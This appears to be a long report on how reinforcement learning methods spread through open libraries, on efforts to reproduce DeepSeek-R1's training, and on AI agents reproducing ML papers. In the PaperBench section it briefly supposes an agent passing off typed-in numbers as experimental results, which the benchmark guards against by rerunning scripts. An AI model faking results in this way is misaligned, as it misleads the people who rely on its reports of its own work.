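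Ease of use seems to have mattered a good deal in the choice between TensorFlow and PyTorch. In the original TensorFlow, the programmer first described the whole computation graph and then ran it. PyTorch runs each line immediately and builds the graph as it goes, so a programmer can check the PPO ratio by printing it. Several interviewees found TensorFlow's approach counter-intuitive and had switched to PyTorch for that reason. Google later gave TensorFlow 2.0 an interface much like PyTorch's.

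When users move to a new framework, someone has to rewrite each algorithm before they can use it there, and can get the details wrong again.

### Libraries for language models

A library for reinforcement learning on language models also has to run and synchronize separate software for generating text and for training, because the two stages work differently. A CartPole agent picks an action almost instantly, but a language model may have to write thousands of tokens, one after another, before the program can score an answer. Training can then process all of those tokens together. vLLM and SGLang generate text quickly for many prompts at once, while FSDP and Megatron-LM divide the training of a large model among many processors.

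Reinforcement learning is harder to run on large language models because training takes much more memory than generating answers. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB at two bytes per weight, which just fits on a GPU with 80 GB. Training it with Adam typically takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the gradients and running averages must be stored as well as the weights. That comes to 512 GB, or at least seven such GPUs, before any text is loaded. The training software therefore splits the model differently from the generating software. After every update, the library has to rearrange the new weights and send them to the generating software, or the next answers will come from an old policy.

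verl, one of the main libraries of this kind, hides the rearranging. Its design comes from *HybridFlow* (2024), which lets a user describe the flow of data between the models in a few lines. In its experiments, the system ran between 1.53 and 20.57 times as fast as earlier ones. With such a wide range, the gain evidently depends on the size of the model and the cluster, and a prospective user should probably not expect the upper figure.

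Even a fast system wastes time if generation and training take turns. Suppose one group of processors needs 60 seconds to generate a batch of answers and another needs 30 to train on it. They finish a batch every 90 seconds if they take turns, but every 60 if the first group generates the next batch while the second trains. AReaL, a library from 2025, works in this asynchronous way, and *Relax* (2026) gives its speedup as up to 2.77 times. prime-rl, from the company Prime Intellect, is also asynchronous.

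The drawback is that some answers come from a policy one or more updates old. PPO can tolerate slightly stale answers because its ratio compares the new policy with the one that produced the data, but its clip was meant for small differences between the two. AReaL therefore uses a modified PPO that allows for stale answers.

A related problem can appear even when the stages take turns. The generating and training software may give slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights, for instance because they round numbers differently. *PR2* (2026), a paper on training language models, cites a post by Feng Yao and colleagues titled "Your efficient RL framework secretly brings you off-policy RL training". This mismatch makes unreliable the earlier section's test for PPO programs, in which every ratio should equal 1 on the first minibatch. If the old probabilities come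 from the generating software, the ratios can differ from 1 even though the programmer has copied the formula correctly.

In 2026 the libraries overlap a good deal but have different strengths. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names verl, OpenRLHF and slime among the widely used libraries. verl works with all four of the generation and training programs named above. OpenRLHF makes it fairly simple to launch PPO and other methods on several machines. slime closely integrates generation and training for very large runs, and lets users customize how they produce training data.

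Hugging Face's library, TRL, is older than any of these; its repository dates from 2020. Its listed authors include Shengyi Huang, who also led the work on CleanRL and the 37 details of PPO. So some of the knowledge about getting PPO to work on Atari probably reached language model training through Huang as well as through code.

### Do methods in libraries spread faster?

All the practitioners Langenkamp and Yue interviewed described open-source tools as crucial to their work. This is good evidence that people depend on the tools, but it doesn't show how fast methods would have spread without them. The study identifies plausible ways the tools could help. They make experiments quicker, get people to use the same formats, and create communities where users answer each other's questions and sometimes become developers.

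Download and repository statistics are not very informative. By May 2024, Baselines had 15,356 stars and 4,818 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. A star is a sort of bookmark, and a fork is a copy that its owner may never run. Many people noticed Baselines, but these counts don't measure how many used its PPO program or would otherwise have written their own.

The time between a paper and a library release is closer to what matters:

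| Method | Publication | Library release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2013 | Baselines, May 2017 | more than three years |
| IQN, a successor to DQN | conference talk in July 2018 | Dopamine, August 2018 | about a month |
| PPO | 20 July 2017 | Baselines, 20 July 2017 | none |

How soon a library includes a new algorithm depends mostly on who wrote the library, so the shorter delays are not good evidence that libraries had become much faster. OpenAI invented PPO and also ran Baselines, so it could release the algorithm and its library version on the same day. Castro and Bellemare thank Will Dabney and Georg Ostrovski, two of the inventors of IQN, for their help with Dopamine. DQN, by contrast, came from DeepMind, and OpenAI had to reproduce it from outside. DQN was also spreading before 2017, because researchers had been writing their own versions for years, including the one with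 the wrongly clipped error.

A method may also be in many libraries because it was already popular, since library developers have limited time and prefer methods that people already want. PPO and ACER allow a rough check on whether inclusion in a library is enough to spread a method, because OpenAI published both in Baselines in 2017. If it were enough, the two should have spread about equally, but PPO became a standard method and ACER did not, although ACER won more of the Atari games by final score. OpenAI called ACER "far more complicated than PPO". It also made PPO its default method, which must have helped. Still, being easy to understand and modify seems to have mattered more than being available.

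To estimate a library's effect on the spread of a method convincingly, a researcher could track how often papers use the method before and after the library adds it, and compare this with similar methods that the library left out. The comparison would still be imperfect because developers choose which methods to add.

A library can save a lot of duplicated work while speeding up the field much less, although the labor saved is easier to estimate than the time. If 100 groups each took 53.5 days to reimplement a method, which was Raff's median, they would spend nearly 15 years in total. A good library could save most of that work. But the groups would be working at the same time, so each would get the method only about two months sooner.

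An open library makes a bigger difference to people who could not have written the program themselves. Brookings' *Five ways that open source software shapes AI policy* argues that good open-source code greatly expands what the average data scientist can do. For someone who would have given up on implementing PPO from the paper, the library saves more than two months.

The case that open libraries speed the spread of methods is probably strongest for language models. GRPO's group advantage takes only a line or two of code, but a team that wants to try it on a model with 32 billion weights also needs software to divide the model, generate the answers and move the weights. Open libraries such as verl, on which ByteDance and Tsinghua University built *DAPO*, provide that software, so a researcher can now test an idea about the advantage without first becoming an expert on clusters.

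*SLM Lab* (2019) claims that reinforcement learning research can advance only as quickly as researchers implement new algorithms and publish reproducible results. This omits the time it takes to come up with those algorithms. Better libraries would have made GRPO quicker to code in 2018, but they would not have given researchers a reason to develop it.

### Shared mistakes and narrow choices

A library spreads its defaults and errors along with its methods. OpenAI's PPO program treats a time limit as if the task had ended, a mistake that was easy to make in Gym because its interface did not clearly separate the two. In Hopper, the value network then learns to predict zero in situations worth about 300 points to a good agent. Gymnasium now gives one signal for a time limit and another for a real ending, such as a fall.

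When ten groups write their own programs, they will make different errors, and the conflicting results may alert someone. If all ten call the same faulty library function, their results will agree and seem to confirm each other. But a shared library also has more people looking for errors, and one correction helps everyone who updates. I think shared code is better on the whole, as long as someone is still correcting it.

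OpenAI has put Baselines into maintenance, promising only bug fixes and small updates, and the project had 498 open issues in May 2024. Spinning Up is in maintenance too. OpenAI (2018) warned from the start that Spinning Up's algorithms might not match the best published results and that researchers should be careful about using them for comparisons. A user who calls the library's PPO function with the default settings may never see that warning.

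Libraries also make some kinds of research easier than others. Gym supported only tasks with a single agent. Its designers listed tasks with several agents as future work at its launch, and *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) noted six years later that they were still missing. Another library, PettingZoo, already supported them by then, but before its release a student would have found it much less work to study one agent than two.

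Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell suspect that something similar has favored deep learning over other kinds of AI. A PyTorch user can usually solve a technical problem with one web search. Fast Downward, the most popular open tool for automated planning (a method that searches for a sequence of actions), is difficult to install, and they often had to ask on a special forum. They also found more than 15,000 job advertisements mentioning deep learning and eight mentioning automated planning. But companies may want deep learning because it works better on their problems, and good tools may follow the demand. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell accept that they can't separate these causes.

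### Why companies pay for free software

Google, Meta, OpenAI and ByteDance have all paid for software that their competitors can use, partly because it helps them recruit. OpenAI's announcement of PPO ends by inviting readers to apply for a job and asking applicants to mention that they read the post. New employees who already know a company's tools are useful from their first day. Outside improvements also help the company's own products, and Google, which rents out computers, gains customers as more people use machine learning.

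A sponsor also gains some control because its developers decide which hardware works well with a framework and what the default settings are. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of Hugging Face, which can choose whether to put more effort into supporting Google's chips or those of Graphcore, a smaller company. A chip with fast specifications won't attract many users if the popular libraries run badly on it.

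*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that talk of openness often distracts from how concentrated the AI industry is. It also argues that people wrongly apply ideas from free software to AI, because the right to read, change and share code gives a user nearly everything needed to compete in ordinary software, while competing in AI also requires data and a large amount of computing power. Lawfare makes a similar point about open models, but expects some of the benefits of open-source software to carry over.

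Open code limited what the sponsors of these libraries could do. Google could not keep researchers on TensorFlow once they preferred PyTorch, and had to make TensorFlow more like PyTorch. When OpenAI stopped developing Gym, the Farama Foundation and others continued it as Gymnasium. But most researchers who left TensorFlow moved to PyTorch, which came from Meta, so they still depended on a large company.

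A library that runs on one computer is also much easier to take over. Gymnasium's maintainers can test CartPole on a laptop. Anyone who took over verl would need a cluster of GPUs to test changes on the largest models, and few groups outside big companies have one.

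## How quickly did others reproduce the training of reasoning models?

In early 2025 a programmer could download verl and write GRPO's group advantage in an afternoon, but training a reasoning model took much more work. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to make chains that end in right answers more likely. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model to attract wide attention, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, with a description of its training, and within days others began trying to reproduce that training.

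| Date | Release | Model size (parameters) | What it offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1 | undisclosed | proof that such a model was possible | method, data, weights |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | weights and a description of the method | training code, data, many settings |
| January 2025 | TinyZero | 0.5 to 7 billion | the training method at work on a number game | general mathematics |
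| from January 2025 | Open-R1 | 7 billion in the first months | open data and code for imitating R1 | R1's own reinforcement learning run |
| March 2025 | DAPO | 32 billion | a higher score than DeepSeek's run on the same base model | R1 itself |
| March 2025 | SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.5 to 32 billion | the method at work on ten base models | R1's level of performance |

### Four months from o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1 worked but explained little about how to build it. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the older GPT-4o solved about 10%. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and reported that scores kept rising with more training and with more thinking time per question. It did not name the algorithm or disclose the data or model size.

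OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival with the full chains could have trained a model to imitate them without doing its own reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek matched o1's published results about four months after o1's launch in September 2024. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 and the December version of o1 solved 79.2%. However, DeepSeek may have begun working on reasoning models before o1's launch. The supplement describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, and appears to date the experiment to before the launch. If so, the four-month gap does not measure how long it took to reproduce o1.

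R1 also needed a strong base model, one trained to predict text but not yet to reason at length. DeepSeek released its own, DeepSeek-V3, in December 2024. The final reinforcement learning runs took 198 hours for a first version, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours for R1, which together is less than 12 days. So most of the four months probably went into the base model and smaller experiments.

By March 2025, xAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team and the developers of Kimi had also produced reasoning models. *DAPO* cited these models and criticized their reports for concealing the key parts of the training methods.

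### What DeepSeek gave away

In R1-Zero's simple training recipe, the model answers questions that a program can check and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the policy. For R1, which has a longer recipe, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a small set of readable chains of thought, then used reinforcement learning, then trained on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

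Most people who wanted a reasoning model didn't have to reproduce the training, because they could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 had 10.9 million downloads from Hugging Face by September 2025.

DeepSeek also showed how to pass the skill on to smaller models. It trained several of them to imitate the 800,000 examples, a method called distillation, which here involved no reinforcement learning. The supplement compares the results on AIME 2024:

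| Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning only | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distillation from R1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distillation from R1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distillation from R1 | 28.9 |

A distilled model with 7 billion parameters beat a model more than four times as large that was trained with reinforcement learning. But distillation requires a better model to imitate, so it spreads existing capabilities without showing how to develop new ones.

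Kowatek's *Hugging Face researchers are trying to build a more open version of DeepSeek's AI "reasoning" model* (2025) reports that the January release came without training code or instructions, which left large gaps for people who wanted to repeat the training. DeepSeek filled some of these gaps in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that the company "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*).

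The supplement gives the training costs, which DeepSeek had not revealed before. It lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the supervised examples and 41,000 for R1. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. This excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American. It also seems to exclude the trial runs on smaller models, which the supplement mentions but does not list in the cost table. A group might pay $294,000 if it copied only the successful runs and got everything right at the first attempt, but it should expect to pay more if it is still working out the method.

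The supplement also sorts the training questions by kind: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 66,000 general requests for which other models supply the reward. DeepSeek still did not publish the questions themselves.

Some of the most useful pages for someone reproducing the work describe what failed. DeepSeek tried to reward each step of the reasoning separately, but had trouble deciding what counts as a step and whether each step was right. It also tried the tree search that AlphaGo Zero uses, but a language model can continue a sentence in vastly more ways than a Go player can move, and DeepSeek couldn't train a value network good enough to guide the search.

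### TinyZero, Open-R1 and SimpleRL-Zoo

TinyZero, by Jiayi Pan and others at Berkeley, appeared within a week of R1. The researchers trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to propose a solution, check it and try another, for under $30 of computing. A model with 0.5 billion parameters did not learn this. TinyZero was good evidence that the basic method works outside DeepSeek. But trying combinations and checking them is nearly all that Countdown requires, so success at it is little evidence of how well the method would work on competition mathematics.

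Hugging Face had the more ambitious plan of rebuilding R1's data and training in the open within a few weeks, partly on a cluster of 768 H100 GPUs, as Kowatek reports. The Open-R1 repository dates from 24 January, and by early April it had 23,679 stars on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms (2025). That is more than OpenAI's Baselines had collected in seven years, but many people starred Open-R1 while the reproduction was still only planned. In a comment under Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, one of the post's authors wrote that the post introduced the project and did not claim to have reproduced R1 yet.

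In February, Hugging Face released about 220,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. This repeated DeepSeek's distillation, but not the reinforcement learning of the full-sized model. The dataset was useful to others because DeepSeek had kept its own 800,000 examples private.

SimpleRL-Zoo, led by a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested how far the method depends on the base model. The researchers applied similar training to ten base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, using questions from two public mathematics datasets. Most of the models improved, but they behaved quite differently during training. Some improved without writing longer answers, although many people had treated increasing length as the sign that a model was learning to reason.

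### From 30 to 50 on AIME

The ByteDance and Tsinghua team had a clearer target: DeepSeek's score of 47 on AIME 2024, which came from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B alone. Anyone could download that starting model, and plain GRPO took it to 30. The team then made five changes, one on top of another:

| Change | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | +6 |
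| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | +2 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | +1 |
| Replace questions that teach nothing | 50 | +8 |

The first change, made in *DAPO*, leaves out of the loss any answers that hit the length limit. The program cuts them off before the final answer, so they count as wrong. Without the change, training would penalize the model even when its reasoning was good but slow.

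The second change is to the clip that GRPO takes from PPO. With ε = 0.2, the ratio of new to old probability has an upper limit of 1.2. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.01, raising it above 0.012 on that batch does not improve the objective. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the clip never limits its increase. Common tokens can therefore become almost certain while rare ones, including those that express ideas worth trying, gain very little. The team saw the policy's entropy fall quickly, until the answers to some questions were nearly identical and GRPO had little to compare within the group.

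*DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The rare token can now go from 0.01 to 0.0128, and this small difference compounds over batches. If a token's probability rose by the full allowance on every batch, it would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team kept the lower limit because loosening it would have made it easier to push the probabilities of rare tokens down to zero.

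The third change replaces the sudden penalty for excessive length with a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, earns 0.5 instead of 1.

Fourth, *DAPO* averages over all the tokens in all the answers at once, whereas GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 10,000, GRPO gives each answer half the weight, so a token in the long answer counts a hundredth as much as one in the short answer. GRPO therefore barely discourages any particular piece of repetition or gibberish in a long answer. The change added only one point, but the team reports that it made training more stable.

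The last change deals with groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. The advantages in such a group are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. Groups with only right answers become more common as the model improves. If it solves a question 90% of the time, all 16 answers will be right in about 19% of groups, and at 99% this rises to about 85%. *DAPO* keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of ones with both right and wrong answers. The model has to generate more answers, but the team found that it needed fewer updates, so training didn't take longer overall.

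The individual gains are much less certain than the overall rise from 30 to 50. Each score averages 32 passes through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, or 960 answers, so random variation in the answers alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The one-point gain from equal weighting is smaller than that, and a second training run with another seed might have changed the score by more. Replacing uninformative questions added eight points as the last change, but it might have added more or less as the first.

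### Was it a reproduction?

The settings that DeepSeek published in September make it possible to compare the two runs, which nobody outside the company could do properly in March:

| Setting | DeepSeek's run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Questions | mathematics, programming, science | 17,000 in mathematics |
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers per batch | 8,192 | 8,192 |
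| Updates per batch | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.000002 | 0.000001 |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | small | none |
| AIME 2024 | 47 | 50 |

The batch settings are identical, but the length limits are very different, which may explain part of the original shortfall. DeepSeek's limit of 32,768 tokens would have cut off fewer answers, so DeepSeek may never have had much of the problem that lowered the ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers' score by six points. Those researchers didn't have DeepSeek's settings or code, so they had to discover such problems from their own failed runs.

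The questions differed too. The team collected problems from the web and from competition sites and had a language model rewrite them so that each answer was a whole number. For example, the original answer to one problem was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten version states that the answer has the form k − m√n, and the solver has to find k + m + n, which is 19. A simple program can check a whole number reliably, but it might reject a correct expression written in an unusual way.

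Even the final scores are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per problem in its AIME tests, and the two groups sampled answers with different settings, so the three-point lead could easily come from the measurement. It is safer to say that *DAPO* reached about the same level, with roughly half as many updates, 56 days after R1 came out. It used new data and a changed algorithm, and it does not report how much computing it used. Its code and data are public, so the next group could start from a working program.

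People had already met similar difficulties in training language models from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. OpenAI published code for an early version of this method in 2019. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) documented details of that code that others had often overlooked and replicated it in PyTorch and JAX.

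One such detail is the small constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero, which TensorFlow 1 and PyTorch add at different points in the formula. With the usual settings, the constant is effectively about 32 times as large in TensorFlow at the first update. If the constant and a weight's gradient are both 0.00001, PyTorch changes that weight by half the learning rate and TensorFlow by about 3% of it. A line-by-line PyTorch copy of the 2019 program could therefore make much larger early updates than the original.

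### Gains that looked better than they were

Later in 2025, several groups argued that the early replications had misread some of their own results. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues pointed out two biases in GRPO's formula. The first comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. The second comes from averaging within each answer, which *DAPO* had also changed. When two answers are both wrong, this averaging gives the longer one a smaller penalty per token, so training favors longer wrong answers.

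This matters for interpreting R1-Zero. DeepSeek's supplement reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training, and the ByteDance and Tsinghua team describes reflection as emergent. But the averaging could partly explain why answers grew longer. Liu and colleagues also found that some base models, including DeepSeek's, already produced passages of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek acknowledges something similar, noting that its base model had been trained on a large amount of reasoning from the web, from which reinforcement learning could pick out what worked.

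In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under common conditions and found that many of the reported gains from reinforcement learning were small or within the noise. Most of these claims concerned small models, often ones already distilled from R1. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a single pass has a standard error of about nine points if a model has an even chance on every problem. The criticism applies less to *DAPO*, which used 32 passes and reported a 20-point rise.

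In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards unrelated to its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

A plausible explanation is that the clip holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so training with random rewards tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes short pieces of Python code while it reasons, and its answers are more accurate when it does. Writing code more often would therefore raise its score, even though the random rewards give it no information about mathematics.

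Many groups had tested their methods only on Qwen models, which were open, strong and available in convenient sizes. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, a 25-point improvement on such a model is not enough to show that a new method contributed anything. Training with random rewards would be an easy control, and testing on a second model family would be a better one.

Reinforcement learning does teach these models something. DeepSeek used it to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, which then solved 18.1% of the problems on AIME 2025, compared with 4.6% for the standard version. The model can't have memorized those problems, because the exam took place in February 2025.

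### Same weights, different probabilities

The mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them was still causing trouble in 2026. Engineers use different programs and number formats for the same weights because generation has to be fast and training has to be precise. In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe sudden training collapses as a persistent and costly problem and trace them to this mismatch.

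Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the training software gives it 0.013. If the program calculates the ratio from these two numbers, the ratio is 1.3 before any learning has happened. That is already above *DAPO*'s raised limit, so a good answer can't make the token more likely. If the program instead computes both probabilities with the training software, the ratio starts at 1, but the model then learns from answers that a slightly different policy generated.

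One remedy is to use the same 16-bit number format in both programs. But the format that helps most covers a narrower range of values, so large gradients can overflow, and differences between the programs' low-level routines remain. Another is to ignore the tokens on which the two programs disagree most. Liu and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from each token's advantage, equal to the gap between its two probabilities. When they applied the penalty to every token, the model learned more slowly because harmless differences were being corrected too. They then applied it only when the mismatch passed a threshold. In their tests, this prevented the collapse that occurred with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and it also improved models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. Other groups still need to check these results with different software.

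### Ceilings and speeds

With so many proposed fixes, it became hard to know which ones a group should copy. Khatri and colleagues tried to find out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly three times what DeepSeek reports for R1. They found that a model's score during training tends to follow an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (H / C)^B)

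C is the computing time used so far, H is the time needed to cover half the distance to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. A change to the recipe can raise the ceiling or help the model approach the same ceiling sooner.

In an invented example, two recipes both start from zero with B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50 and reaches half of it in 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has a ceiling of 60 but needs 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours, X scores 25 and Y scores 12, so a researcher could reasonably drop Y. Their scores are equal at 14,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours Y leads 58 to 50.

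Khatri and colleagues found that how a program averages losses, normalizes advantages and orders questions mostly affects how fast the model improves. Many of the early papers had argued over these parts of GRPO. The choice of loss function changed the ceiling on the model's performance, as did computing its last layer with more precise numbers, which reduces the mismatch between generation and training. Larger models and longer answers also raised the ceiling. The researchers ran most of the comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter model and on mathematics, so the results might differ for other models and subjects.

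If this is right, small groups can easily choose the wrong recipe, because they only have enough computing time to observe the early part of the curve. A fit to that part may predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues predicted the outcome of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier stages, but they needed a great deal of computing time to show that such predictions can work.

### What set the delay

DeepSeek had published GRPO, the core of the method, in February 2024, seven months before o1, so the algorithm was not what held people back. PPO would probably have done as well, since in DeepSeek's supplement well-tuned PPO comes close to GRPO on mathematics problems.

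The same comparison shows how an inherited setting could have discouraged someone using PPO. The algorithm's parameter λ determines how directly a reward affects earlier actions, and most open programs set it to 0.95. A token 100 places before the end of an answer then receives the final reward with a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, and depends on the value network for the rest. With that default, PPO did much worse than GRPO. Setting λ to 1, which gives every token the reward at full weight, removed most of the difference.

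The base model mattered more. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It succeeded with models of 32 billion parameters or more. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B, no larger than the models that failed, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after similar training, so a model's pretraining data seems to matter as well as its size. Someone who tried the right method on an unsuitable model in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the method didn't work. Outside groups could move quickly in 2025 partly because Alibaba had already released strong Qwen models that they could train.

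Data was probably a smaller obstacle. *DAPO* needed only 17,000 questions, and a team could gather and rewrite that many in weeks. DeepSeek has never published its questions, so nobody can reproduce its training exactly, but the other groups got good results without them.

Compute limited both university groups and Hugging Face. DeepSeek's run on Qwen2.5-32B took over 10,000 updates with 512 answers each, so the model had to write more than five million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. Few university groups could pay for that even once. Hugging Face had 768 GPUs, enough to complete R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours in about five and a half days. But a team without the recipe has to expect several failed runs for each one that works, and other projects need the cluster too.

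A well-equipped team therefore seems to have spent most of the eight weeks between R1 and *DAPO* on the details of length limits, clipping, averaging and the choice of questions. Complete code from DeepSeek would have saved much of that time. For smaller groups, a suitable base model and enough compute mattered more, so they mostly worked with small models, whose results were the easiest to misread.

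The lack of a well-known rerun of R1 at full size is only weak evidence that one would be difficult. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications made it fairly clear that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. A group with $294,000 also has little reason to train a model it can download for free when it could spend the money trying to train a better one.

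## Can AI agents now do the implementing, or the designing?

Companies now give AI agents much of the work of coding, running and debugging experiments. These agents are language models that can run commands, edit files and search the web, and they may work for hours on a single instruction. Most tests of them cover machine learning in general, so only part of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

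### Rebuilding a paper from scratch

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents roughly the task that Raff had set himself. It uses 20 papers from the ICML 2024 conference, four of them on deep reinforcement learning. The agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code, including a script that runs the experiments. It may not look at the authors' own program. The testers then run the script on a fresh computer, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

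The testers wrote a marking scheme for each paper with one of its authors. Each scheme is a tree that splits the paper into smaller and smaller requirements. The smallest ones, 8,316 across all the papers, are each marked pass or fail. Some cover whether the code looks correct, others whether an experiment ran, and others whether its result matches the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the parts below it.

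An agent can earn a respectable mark without reproducing a paper's result. For example, a grading scheme for the PPO paper might give a weight of 1 to coding the learning rule and 3 to the experiment on Hopper. Within the experiment, writing the code and running it might each have a weight of 1, and matching the published score a weight of 2. An agent that codes the rule perfectly and runs the experiment, but doesn't match the published score, would get 100% for the first part and 50% for the second, or 62.5% overall.

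An expert needs tens of hours to mark one attempt, so a language model did the marking, at about $66 per attempt. On five attempts that people had also marked, the model had an F1 score of 0.83, where F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

These are the original scores for three of the models:

| Model | Could stop when it liked | Had to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
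| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The second setup also included an instruction to work in small steps. This nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, so a low score may be partly due to the instructions.

For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt counted. On three papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead for the first few hours, while people were presumably still reading, but it hardly improved after the first hour.

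o1 was much better at writing code than at getting results. When only the code counted, it scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test. The agents' scripts also ran for just 5.5 minutes on average, although they could have run for 12 hours. Testing a reinforcement learning program with several seeds usually takes hours, so few of these scripts can have repeated experiments of that kind properly.

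The scores are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. It also describes a benchmark in which the agent receives a paper's code and data and has to rerun everything. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. This task is easier than PaperBench, because the code already settles all the details that the paper leaves out.

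High PaperBench scores would be harder to interpret for newer models, because the authors' code for almost all the papers is online and a model may have seen it in training. The average score also combines the reinforcement learning papers with 16 others, so we can't tell from it whether unlucky seeds and silent bugs cause agents as much trouble as they caused Rahtz.

### Two unpublished questions

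In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were under review at NeurIPS and not yet public, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. They then asked the papers' own authors to grade the results as conference reviewers. They call this method a shadow evaluation.

One question was whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without access to the correct answers, that a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate because the data has changed. Both require a new method and evidence that it works, as designing a reinforcement learning algorithm does, although neither question concerns such an algorithm.

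The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional GPU credits. They did all the engineering, surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers had to repair only one bug, in the software that connects the model to its tools. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but by then the agents had finished the technical work. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

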